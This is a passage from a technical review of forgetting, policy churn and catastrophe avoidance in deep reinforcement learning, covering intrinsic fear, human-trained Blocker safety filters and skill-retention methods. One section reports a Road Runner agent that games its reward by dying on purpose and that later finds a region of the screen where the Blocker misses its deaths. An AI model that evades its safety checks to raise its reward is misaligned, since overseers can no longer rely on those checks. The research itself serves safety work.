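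An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that where an agent starts can, by itself, greatly affect its performance. They extended their branching task to four stages and trained pairs of agents with the same network size and training budget. One agent in each pair always started at the first stage, while the other started at all four stages for part of its training. In all 20 pairs with a low-capacity network, the second agent later earned more when both started at the first stage. Its measured interference was lower, averaging 0.039 against 0.259 for the first agent. High-capacity agents already performed well and gained little from the varied starts. Some of the Memento agent's advantage may therefore come from its starting position rather than its separate weights.

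### Prediction errors in other segments

A second experiment measured interference more directly. Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score, since a change in score often marks a milestone such as picking up a key. DQN agents compute their training targets with a target network, an older copy of the main network that the algorithm updates only occasionally. Between updates, while the targets stayed fixed, the researchers trained the network on one segment and recorded how the temporal-difference error changed in all the others.

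In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the error in the others. The same was true of Qbert, except that the opening segment got consistently worse. The researchers examined the first five segments of Montezuma's Revenge, and training on any of them increased the error in the other four. Breakout also showed interference, and training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. The Memento agent had made little progress in Pong and Qbert but had improved in the other two games, which fits the explanation. However, the comparison covers only four games, which the researchers had picked for that contrast.

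Prioritized replay probably made the problem worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, training batches came almost entirely from the first segment of the game early in training, and almost entirely from the latest segment later. The early rooms therefore became rare in the training data, even though the agent passed through them in every episode. Losing competence in these rooms, unlike in a rarely visited state, can hold down the average score because every episode depends on them.

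A larger prediction error does not necessarily mean worse play, because the best action may still have the highest estimated value. To find out whether behaviour has changed, we have to compare the actions themselves.

### Churn after a single update

Churn is the change that a training update causes in a network's outputs for states outside the training batch. It is interference measured over one update or a few. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how far a policy π moves in state s when an update turns it into π′:

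W(π, π′ | s) = ½ × Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, summed over all actions a

For greedy policies, W is 1 if the greedy action in s has changed and 0 otherwise, so its average over a set of states is the share of states where the greedy action has changed. The researchers measured W on states from the replay buffer, at moments when the target network was exactly one update behind the main network.

Across 15 Atari games, a single update to Double DQN, a refined version of DQN, changed the greedy action in about 9% of states, even though the update used only 32 transitions. For R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network, the figure was about 6%. Changing the greedy action in 10% of states thus took about one update, but when Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many it would take, the median guess was 1,000.

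Churn remained high when the researchers kept the training data fixed and when they replaced the moving targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear function on top. They attribute churn to noisy updates combined with a deep network in which any update can affect every state.

Much of this change is harmless. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after the score had stopped improving. In Catch, a toy game small enough to analyse state by state, late changes occurred mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference, and critical actions changed less and less often.

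### How value churn and policy churn feed each other

Agents with a separate actor and critic have churn in both networks. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the change in the critic's estimate for a pair (s̄,ā) outside the batch, after an update on (s,a) with learning rate α and temporal-difference error δ, as

ΔQ(s̄,ā) ≈ α × [∇Q(s̄,ā) · ∇Q(s,a)] × δ(s,a)

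The gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, so their dot product is large when both estimates depend strongly on the same weights. The same is true in the earlier example with "go" and "stop", where the dot product of the gradients for states A and B is 0.5, the share of w that enters the logit in B.

Value churn also alters the critic's slope, which guides the next actor update, as it did on the pendulum. The actor update changes actions in states outside its own batch. Those actions enter the critic's targets through Q(s′, π(s′)), so the next critic update trains the critic on altered targets. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. PPO limits policy changes only in states in the current batch, so the policy can change by more than that limit in other states.

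Their remedy, called CHAIN, draws a second random batch from the replay buffer, the reference batch, and penalises changes on it. For the critic, the algorithm minimises

L(θₜ) + λ × average of [Q(s̄,ā; θₜ) − Q(s̄,ā; θₜ₋₁)]² over the reference batch

Here L is the usual loss on the training batch, θₜ are the current weights and θₜ₋₁ are the weights before the last update. For the actor, the penalty uses the distance between the two policies' outputs. The method partly reverses the change from the previous update. Ideally it would penalize the change from the coming update, but the weights it will produce do not exist yet. An automatic version adjusts λ to keep the penalty at a fixed proportion of the main loss, such as 5%. The second batch doubles the data per update, but Tang and Berseth found that running time stayed about the same.

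CHAIN helped most with large networks. The table shows average returns for PPO on three simulated robots after 10 million steps, with networks four times the usual width.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,795 | 4,668 |

With ordinary networks the results were more mixed. In one comparison, CHAIN improved PPO on two robots and made little difference on two others.

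Stronger regularization can also hurt performance. Shi and colleagues penalized overlap between a network's internal representations in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. On a hopping task, a light penalty raised the return from 177 to 184, but one ten times as strong lowered it to 103.

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, applied the method to agents that learn a sequence of tasks. They found that churn grows as a network loses its ability to learn new things. In 16 ProcGen benchmark games, each with a sequence of five levels, reducing churn raised PPO's combined score from 55.0 to 101.8. The best competing method scored 77.3, and restarting with a new network at every level scored 70.8. These scores measure how well the agent learns its current level, not whether it can still play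 earlier ones.

### When churn is useful

Churn can also help an agent explore. Atari agents usually take a random action in a small share of steps (1% in the Double DQN experiments). When Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions, the agent still learned well in many games, because its greedy policy changed so quickly that it produced varied data. They also had the target network choose the actions, which removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour. This sometimes lowered performance, and when they removed the random actions as well, performance collapsed in most games.

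However, a designer can reduce churn considerably before exploration suffers. Using a separate acting network, refreshed about once every 1,000 updates, kept most of churn's benefit to exploration. Schaul and colleagues also suggest that churn tends to make the agent try actions the network rates as nearly optimal, which may be safer than random exploration where some actions are deadly. That advantage depends on accurate value estimates, which an agent may lack in a rare state.

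### Measuring churn in rare states

None of these averages measures rare states separately. Schaul and colleagues and Tang and Berseth both took their reference states from the replay buffer, where a state that accounts for one transition in 100,000 hardly affects the average. CHAIN protects such a state only when it appears in the reference batch. In the 2025 version for PPO, both batches come from the current policy's latest data, so CHAIN doesn't directly protect states that the policy no longer visits.

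In the Catch experiment, other things being equal, the policy changed more in states that training updated more often. Rare states may therefore have less churn, but they can still have more errors. Suppose that in a common state each update makes a correct action wrong with probability 5% and a wrong action correct with probability 50%, because new data soon fix mistakes. In the long run, the action changes in 9% of updates and is wrong 9% of the time. If both probabilities are 0.5% in a rare state, the action changes in only 0.5% of updates but is wrong half the time.

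An engineer can apply the same measure to a fixed set of rare states, taken from a simulator, incident records or early training data. After each update, the engineer calculates the new policy's average W on these states twice, once against the policy before the update and once against a saved version that handled the states correctly. For continuous actions, the average difference between the policies' actions can replace W. The calculation needs no new episodes. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses a similar measure of how fast a policy's actions change and notes that it takes little compute because it requires only forward passes through the network.

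Comparing the network with the saved version matters because slow drift is almost invisible from one update to the next. In the "go" and "stop" example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and G = 1, w takes about 4,100 updates to rise from 1 to 6. The policy in state B changes by an average of only about 0.0001 per update, but by 0.42 in total. Using the rare states as CHAIN's reference batch has the same limitation, because CHAIN's penalty compares the network only with its previous version and does not pull it back to the saved one.

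The engineer should also track a set of common states. If the policy drifts in the rare states but stays stable in the common ones, interference is a likely cause. Tang and Berseth measured churn on a third batch that they used for neither training nor the penalty. Similarly, an engineer who trains on some of the rare states should keep others aside for measurement, because the network may hold its outputs steady only on the states in its training data. A large W shows that the policy has changed, but the engineer must run episodes from those states to find out whether it has become worse.

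## Pong and Cart-Pole: agents that repeat catastrophes they had learned to avoid

Interference is most serious when it makes an agent repeat a disastrous action it had learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) presents a task simple enough to observe this. A DQN quickly learned to avoid a fatal fall, but kept falling at a steady rate throughout training.

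### A hill with a cliff at the top

In the task, called Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that rises to the right and ends in a cliff. The state is the player's position s, between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent moves left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the next position is

s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

The noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The reward at each step equals s, so the player gets more reward for standing higher on the hill. If s′ goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off, the episode ends and the player gets no more reward.

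A good policy needs only one threshold, below which it moves right and above which it moves left. At s = 0.99, stepping right leads to a fall half the time, and stepping left leads to one about 2% of the time. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it switched back and forth between this policy and one that always moves right, which takes the player from the middle of the hill over the cliff in about 50 steps.

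The reward seems to explain this. Near the threshold, a position further right always gives a slightly higher reward, and the only reason to turn back is the estimated loss from falling. When the agent stops falling, its new data contain the higher rewards but not the loss.

Cart-Pole, a standard test problem, gave a similar result. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it, and earns 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failure rate also settled at a constant level. A 2018 revision of the paper added an on-policy variant of the DQN, because some colleagues suspected that off-policy learning was to blame, but the change did not solve the problem.

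### Why a larger penalty does not last

As in the "go" and "stop" example, a penalty for falling affects training only through transitions that record a fall. Once the buffer has deleted the last of these, increasing the penalty can't help prevent falls, since a penalty of a million has the same effect as a penalty of one. A larger penalty may even make these transitions disappear sooner, because an agent that keeps further from the edge falls less often.

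Lipton and colleagues also tried methods that replayed recorded failures more often, but these did no better than the plain DQN. This may be partly due to the problem Panahi and colleagues later found with isolated transitions, since the buffer may no longer hold the steps that led up to a fall.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' own remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise danger and subtracts its output from the reward. The algorithm works as follows:

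1. The agent acts and stores each transition in its ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number k is called the fear radius.
3. After every step, the algorithm trains the second network, the fear model, on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. The correct output is 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones.
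4. The algorithm then trains the DQN towards a changed target. Leaving out the discount factor, this is

y = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a transition into the catastrophe itself, the target is r − λ.

The danger buffer only grows, and it supplies half of every batch however long ago the last catastrophe happened. The fear model therefore keeps training on danger states even as they become rarer in the DQN's data. Because of the equal split, F is a warning signal that overstates the probability of danger when danger states are rare. If 1% of stored states are danger states, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of only about 1%.

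The DQN can still drift towards the cliff, but it now receives a penalty on entering the danger zone, whether or not a fall follows, so it can relearn to turn back without falling. This works only if the zone begins early enough. With a radius of 5 in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did poorly. In the poor runs, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole up. In the good runs, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the DQN a more gradual warning.

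Lipton and colleagues therefore raised the radius to 20. But early Cart-Pole episodes last fewer than 20 steps, so every state in them counted as dangerous and training broke down. They solved this by increasing λ gradually over the first million steps.

### What intrinsic fear costs and where it failed

The penalty changes the agent's objective, so it could make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues bound how much reward the agent could lose as a result. If the best policy for the original task spends a share ε of its time in the danger zone, and F is at most 1 inside the zone and zero outside it, the penalty lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The best policy for the penalised task earns at least as much penalised reward as that policy, and its ordinary reward is never lower than its penalised reward. Its average ordinary reward is therefore at most λε per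 step below that of the best policy for the original task.

With λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. If ε is 0.025, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes an accurate fear model and an agent that finds the best policy for the penalised task. Lipton and colleagues extend the analysis to a learned fear model, whose error shrinks as it gets more examples. The extended bound includes a term for how much the agent's state visitation distribution shifts between updates, because the examples come from states that earlier policies visited.

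In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN. The 2018 version added three Atari games in which losing a life counted as a catastrophe, and intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN had earned no points after a few thousand episodes, so intrinsic fear raised the score there by helping the agent learn to cross rather than by preventing it from forgetting how.

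In Seaquest, a game of shooting fish underwater, agents with intrinsic fear scored much higher but had about the same catastrophe rate as the plain DQN. They seemed to die less often at first, then switched to a style of play that earned more points but led to more deaths. A penalty can discourage catastrophes, but the agent will accept them if the reward is high enough.

In *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents with neural network function approximation*, Marochko, Johard and colleagues (2017) tried to protect a pole-balancing agent without storing old data. Their method feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs and then trains it to keep reproducing them. With strong pushes on the cart, the agent without pseudorehearsal improved quickly and then collapsed, usually to a level below that of a pole left to fall by itself. Pseudorehearsal raised performance to two or three times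 that level, but it later declined as well.

### A human who blocks the action

Intrinsic fear needs real catastrophes to learn from. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every catastrophe, including the first. In their scheme, a human watches the agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the human sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. Each decision to block or allow an action becomes a labelled example.

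After about 4.5 hours, the researchers train an image classifier, the Blocker, on these labels, and it replaces the human from then on. The Blocker is an early example of a safety filter, a component outside the policy that checks each action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The researchers set its threshold low so that it misses as few dangerous actions as possible, though it also blocks some safe ones.

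Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents it had not trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering it.

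A comparison agent received the penalties, but nothing blocked its actions once the human had left. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best return an agent achieved, so a catastrophe could never benefit the agent. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

### How strong is the evidence for forgetting?

The Pong agent whose actions the Blocker screened also kept attempting catastrophes, in about one episode in 100. It used A3C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm with no replay buffer. A3C samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so the agent could have attempted catastrophes because it occasionally sampled an unlikely action. To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues made the agent deterministic, so that it always took the most probable action, and separately set its learning rate to zero.

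| How the agent picks actions | Attempts per episode while learning (standard error) | Attempts per episode with the learning rate at zero (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Stopping learning cut the random agent's attempts by three quarters and the deterministic agent's to zero. The first reduction is only about twice its standard error, but the second is more than four times its standard error. Random choice explains some attempts, but most depend on continued training.

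The deterministic agent attempted the catastrophic action more often than the random one while learning, which also fits with forgetting. An agent that picks at random still occasionally tries the catastrophic action when that action's probability is low, and each penalty pushes the probability back down. A deterministic agent gets no such correction until the action becomes its first choice.

Saunders and colleagues also found that after an ordinary A3C agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action continued to vary between one in a billion and 0.3. This is direct evidence that the policy learned to avoid the action and then lost that ability, because an agent that had never learned it would not have reached a probability as low as one in a billion.

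It is less clear from the experiment why training has this effect. Setting the learning rate to zero stops all changes to the network, whether they come from a lack of danger data or from noisy updates. Schaul and colleagues measured churn that did not depend on changes in the training data, and Tang and Berseth describe churn in policy networks too. Some of the A3C agent's swings might therefore have happened even with a steady supply of danger data.

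A3C also gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. That bonus probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because it has almost no direct effect on an action whose probability is one in a billion.

A more conclusive experiment would leave the learning rate unchanged and add a fixed share of catastrophic examples to every update. If the attempts stopped, the shortage of such examples would be the likely cause. Freezing the network is also a risky remedy, because it preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment. If the network were frozen when the probability was 0.3, the agent would keep attempting the catastrophe indefinitely.

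The Blocker prevents catastrophes, but it too fails to stop the policy from forgetting how to avoid them. If someone removed the Blocker, the catastrophes would return.

### The cost of labelling catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe observed, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

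C = 0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio was this low only because the agent was still a beginner and often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. At that ratio, collecting the same 120 examples would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted work. Each example of a catastrophe takes about two minutes of labelling at the start of training and 22 hours later on. As an agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, examples of them therefore become scarce both for its own training and for the humans overseeing it.

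Later researchers reduced each of these factors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used catastrophes so easy to recognise that a label took about 0.1 seconds. They also started some episodes near an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it while the human was labelling, so that the agent did not learn to avoid it too soon. Labelling took three to five hours per task. This approach works only if the agent can safely keep making mistakes or a human stops each one in time.

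Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, changed which agent produced the Blocker's training examples. Their agent first learned to predict the effects of its actions and used these predictions to plan, which gave the Blocker more varied data. With 1,000 labelled steps in a small island world, this Blocker caught every dangerous action in the test set, while one trained on an ordinary policy's data caught 96%. With 750 steps, the first Blocker caught 92% and the second caught 100%, but the second did so by blocking almost as many safe actions as dangerous ones.

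The table shows the number of catastrophes during training in their two grid worlds.

| Agent | 4×4 grid, no Blocker | 4×4 grid, with Blocker | Island, no Blocker | Island, with Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| With initial planning | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

On the island, the Blocker alone prevented few catastrophes, and planning alone prevented about half. The combination did much better than either. However, these worlds are tiny, and even the best combination did not prevent every catastrophe.

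### Road Runner finds a gap in the Blocker

The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote. Agents often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, which earns them more points than the harder second level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

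The top of the screen looks different from the rest of the level, and the Blocker presumably misclassified states there. It had learned from the states that a beginner visits, but the trained agent reached different ones. The Blocker's weights were fixed, so forgetting did not cause the error. The agent also had an incentive to find such gaps, since every death that the Blocker missed could raise the agent's score.

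Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but the agent still loses a life about once every 10,000 frames. They suggest bringing the human back to label more frames as the agent's behaviour changes, but the ratio ρ may be much higher by then.

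### Later evidence on recurring catastrophes

Xu and colleagues tested the Blocker on five simulated control tasks. An agent without one kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off, which they attribute to forgetting. They did not repeat the test with a learning rate of zero, so exploration may also have contributed. They also split the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts, and they credit the split with a large drop in catastrophes. But those agents also had a Blocker, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

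Xu and colleagues' clearest revision handles catastrophes that the agent cannot avoid at the last moment. In one task, a moving disc must not enter a forbidden area. The original Blocker worked when the disc could stop in a single step, but it intervened too late when the disc needed about a dozen steps to brake from full speed. They therefore used a learned model of the environment to simulate several steps ahead and let a planner take over if the simulation ended in a catastrophe. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the task, but the designer has to know roughly how far ahead to simulate.

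*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) still uses separate buffers for a robot's failure predictor, because failures become rare as the policy improves.

The original intrinsic fear method requires the agent to experience real catastrophes. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the agent a few recorded image sequences that lead to danger. The agent stores them in a memory network and gets a penalty when its recent observations resemble them. In a simulated street scene, it learned to avoid fatal states without first experiencing them. The result depends on the threshold at which the penalty begins, and some settings made the agent avoid far too much.

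*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for the role of the replay buffer. The researchers trained a simulated car on four kinds of parking space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO lost the first skill soon after the second task began. Soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of a million transitions, didn't begin to lose it until about step 1.25 million. The buffer had then deleted half the data from the first task, and the rest made up about a quarter of its contents, so the skill began to fade well before the data were gone. The old data left the buffer because the researchers changed the task, whereas in Pong this happened because the agent improved.

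Nolle and colleagues also tried PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. By the end of training, the success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without the penalty and 76 points with its best settings.

Agents that forget less are not necessarily safer. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), elastic weight consolidation and experience replay led to less forgetting than methods designed for safety, but more safety violations. A variant intended to preserve the weights of safe policies earned the highest average reward but did not prevent violations. The version that included safety costs in its training objective had the fewest violations and the second-lowest forgetting, but earned less reward.

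## NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge: pre-trained skills lost during fine-tuning

Most of the agents described so far began with untrained networks. Developers often save time by starting with a pre-trained network that already has useful skills. They then train it further on a new task, which is called fine-tuning. If the new task requires an old skill only late in an episode, the agent may lose that skill before it first gets to use it. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, call this the forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. They studied it in two video games and a simulated robot task, and measured the loss by placing agents directly in the states where they needed the skill.

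### Skills that the agent needs only later

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the new task into two sets. CLOSE states are easy to reach from the start, so the agent visits them often. The agent has to pass through CLOSE states to reach FAR states. It therefore seldom sees FAR states early in fine-tuning, before it has learned to handle the CLOSE ones, even if a good policy would spend most of its time in FAR states.

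In a *state coverage gap*, the pre-trained network performs well in the FAR states but not in the CLOSE ones. For example, a robot arm may be able to pick up and place an object but now has to open a drawer first. While it learns to open the drawer, training changes the weights it uses to pick up and place objects.

In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the network has learned to imitate a competent agent reasonably well everywhere, but it makes small errors that add up over an episode. An imitator with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step survives 200 steps only 13% of the time, so it reaches the FAR states much less often than the agent it copied. Fine-tuning then corrects its behaviour in the CLOSE states and may damage it in the FAR ones.

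### A worked example with two states

In one of the paper's examples, an agent can get permanently stuck this way. It starts in state 0. With probability θ it moves to state 1 and receives a reward of 1, and otherwise it stays and receives 0. In state 1, it stays with probability f and receives 1, and otherwise it returns to state 0 and receives −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy moves to state 1 immediately and stays there, for a return of 10.

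A single parameter controls the behaviour in both states, because f = 2|θ − 0.5|. Pre-training took place only in state 1 and left θ at 0. The agent therefore always stays in state 1 if it starts there, but never leaves state 0. Fine-tuning starts in state 0 and adjusts θ to increase

V(0) = 10 × [θ − 0.9θ(1 − f)] / (1 − 0.9f + 0.9θ)

| θ | f | Value of state 0 | Value if f had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
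| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.94 | 3.45 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 5.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 8.11 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Gradient ascent stops at θ = 0.11 because a small step in either direction lowers the value. By then the agent has partly lost the skill it started with, and the value is less than a quarter of what it could be. With a separate parameter for each state, f would stay at 1 and the value would rise to 10.

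Another version of the problem represents the imperfect cloning gap. The agent earns 0.99 for staying in state 0, and the best policy again has a value of 10. The imitator starts with θ at 0.95 instead of the ideal 1, and fine-tuning reduces it to 0.08. The policy's value is then 9.93, so the score barely shows that the agent's chance of moving to state 1 has fallen from 95% to 8%.

The agent forgets more when the network gets similar inputs in the two sets of states. In another toy task, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and the logit for moving right is w times the observation plus a bias b. The agent already knows the way back. When training makes "right" more likely on the way out, it changes the logit on the way back in proportion to 1 − c². When c is small, the inputs in the two phases are similar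 and the agent unlearns the way home. In the experiments, forgetting increased as c got smaller and as the apple got further away.

### Four retention methods

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four knowledge retention methods. In the formulas below, π* is the pre-trained policy with weights θ*, and π is the policy during fine-tuning with weights θ.

**Elastic weight consolidation** adds a penalty for changing important weights:

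Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

The importance Fᵢ of weight i is the average of [∂ log π*(a|s)/∂θᵢ]² over recorded states and actions. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the recorded actions. Once F has been calculated, the old data is no longer needed.

This measure can miss rare states, because a state absent from the records adds nothing to F. It can also give little protection to actions that the policy chooses with near certainty. If there are two actions and the policy chooses the first with probability p, the average squared gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

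**Behavioural cloning** ordinarily means training a network to imitate recorded behaviour. As a retention method, it makes the network rehearse its own earlier behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the algorithm stores a set of states from pre-training together with π*'s action probabilities. It then adds this penalty to the training loss:

average over *stored* states s of KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over actions of π*(a|s) × log[π*(a|s)/π(a|s)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π gives low probability to actions that π* favours.

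**Kickstarting** uses the same divergence but averages it over different states:

average over states s *that the current policy visits* of KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

**Episodic memory** keeps transitions from the old task in the replay buffer and never deletes them. In the robot task, these transitions filled 10,000 of the buffer's 100,000 slots. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, so it was hard to use in the two games, where training used versions of PPO.

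The choice of states matters most when a skill is needed in a rarely visited state. In the "go" and "stop" example, suppose state B makes up 10% of the stored states, but the agent visits it only once in 100,000 steps. Behavioural cloning then gives the divergence in B 10,000 times as much weight as kickstarting does. Kickstarting can still protect B indirectly, because it limits how far the shared weights move during training on A. But this works only if the pre-trained policy already behaves sensibly in A, because otherwise kickstarting pulls the agent back towards poor actions there.

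### NetHack: fine-tuning destroys most of the score

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player explores a dungeon with many levels. Every run has a new dungeon, so the agent has to learn general skills such as fighting and finding food. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network with 33 million parameters that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, the best rule-based NetHack program. The network was trained on a dataset of 115 billion transitions and scored 5,218 points on average, but unlike AutoAscend, it rarely left the first level. The first level was therefore CLOSE and the deeper levels were FAR, which made this an imperfect cloning gap.

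The researchers fine-tuned the network on the game's score with a fast version of PPO. They then evaluated the final agents over 1,000 games.

| Training method | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

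Fine-tuning without a method for retaining pre-trained skills cut the agent's score by seven eighths and left it worse than an agent trained from scratch. Elastic weight consolidation prevented part of the loss. Only behavioural cloning and kickstarting improved on the pre-trained policy's score, which kickstarting doubled.

### The Sokoban level

To measure skills on the deeper levels, the researchers let AutoAscend play until it first reached a given level, then saved the game. They made 200 saves for each level. After every 25 million steps of fine-tuning, they loaded the saves, let the agent continue and counted only the points it added.

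On level 4, both kickstarting and behavioural cloning consistently improved the agent's performance, while elastic weight consolidation helped only temporarily. Sokoban is a side branch of the dungeon where the player solves a puzzle by pushing boxes into place. Behavioural cloning preserved the agent's ability to solve it, but kickstarting struggled to do so. The agent did not reach Sokoban early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting had no Sokoban states on which to compare the fine-tuned policy with the pre-trained one. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on AutoAscend's recorded games, which included Sokoban solutions.

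A difference in how the two methods' penalties changed over time may also have contributed. The kickstarting penalty halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the cloning penalty stayed constant. Testing both methods with constant penalties would show more clearly how much the choice of states matters. The reward also contributed to the forgetting, because solving the puzzle earns no immediate points, although it gives the player equipment that is valuable later.

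Ordinary games did not show that behavioural cloning had preserved the skill. In the final evaluation, the agent trained with behavioural cloning had an average Sokoban score of 0.00, the same as the agent trained without a retention method. The kickstarted agent scored 0.04, probably because it got deeper into the dungeon. Judged by these games alone, kickstarting would seem to preserve the skill better.

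### A general test for lost skills

The same procedure works for any rare state that a simulator can restore. It uses the earlier test, comparing saved versions of the policy with the current one to tell whether a skill was lost or never learned. The evaluator tests the pre-trained policy first, then repeats the test at regular intervals from the same starting states, which also shows roughly when a skill disappears.

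Starting from a saved state, 200 short runs can estimate a success rate near 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the agent reaches that state once in 1,000 games, ordinary play would take about 200,000 games to provide as much data.

One weakness is that the saved states depend on the bot that produced them, AutoAscend. It may have reached Sokoban with better health and equipment than the agent would have. The saves also include only dangers that AutoAscend encountered, so an evaluator may need to add others by hand or by searching for them.

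### Montezuma's Revenge: the skill fades before the agent arrives

Fedus and colleagues studied an agent that could play the early rooms of Montezuma's Revenge but made no progress beyond them. Wołczyk and colleagues reversed this by pre-training an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuning it on the whole game from Room 1, which created a state coverage gap. The agent used PPO with a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

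Throughout training, the researchers also started the agent in Room 7 and checked whether it could earn a coin, pick up an item or leave by a new exit. With fine-tuning alone, its success rate fell considerably before it first reached the room by itself. It began to reach the room at about 20 million steps, and its success rate partly recovered. With behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed close to the pre-trained policy's.

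Behavioural cloning also led to faster learning and a higher final score. Elastic weight consolidation sped up learning too, but its score levelled off below that of fine-tuning alone. Kickstarting failed because the pre-trained policy had never learned the early rooms. In repeat experiments with three other starting rooms for pre-training, behavioural cloning gave a higher score than fine-tuning alone each time, although it did not prevent the initial loss of skill in Room 14.

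### A four-stage robot task

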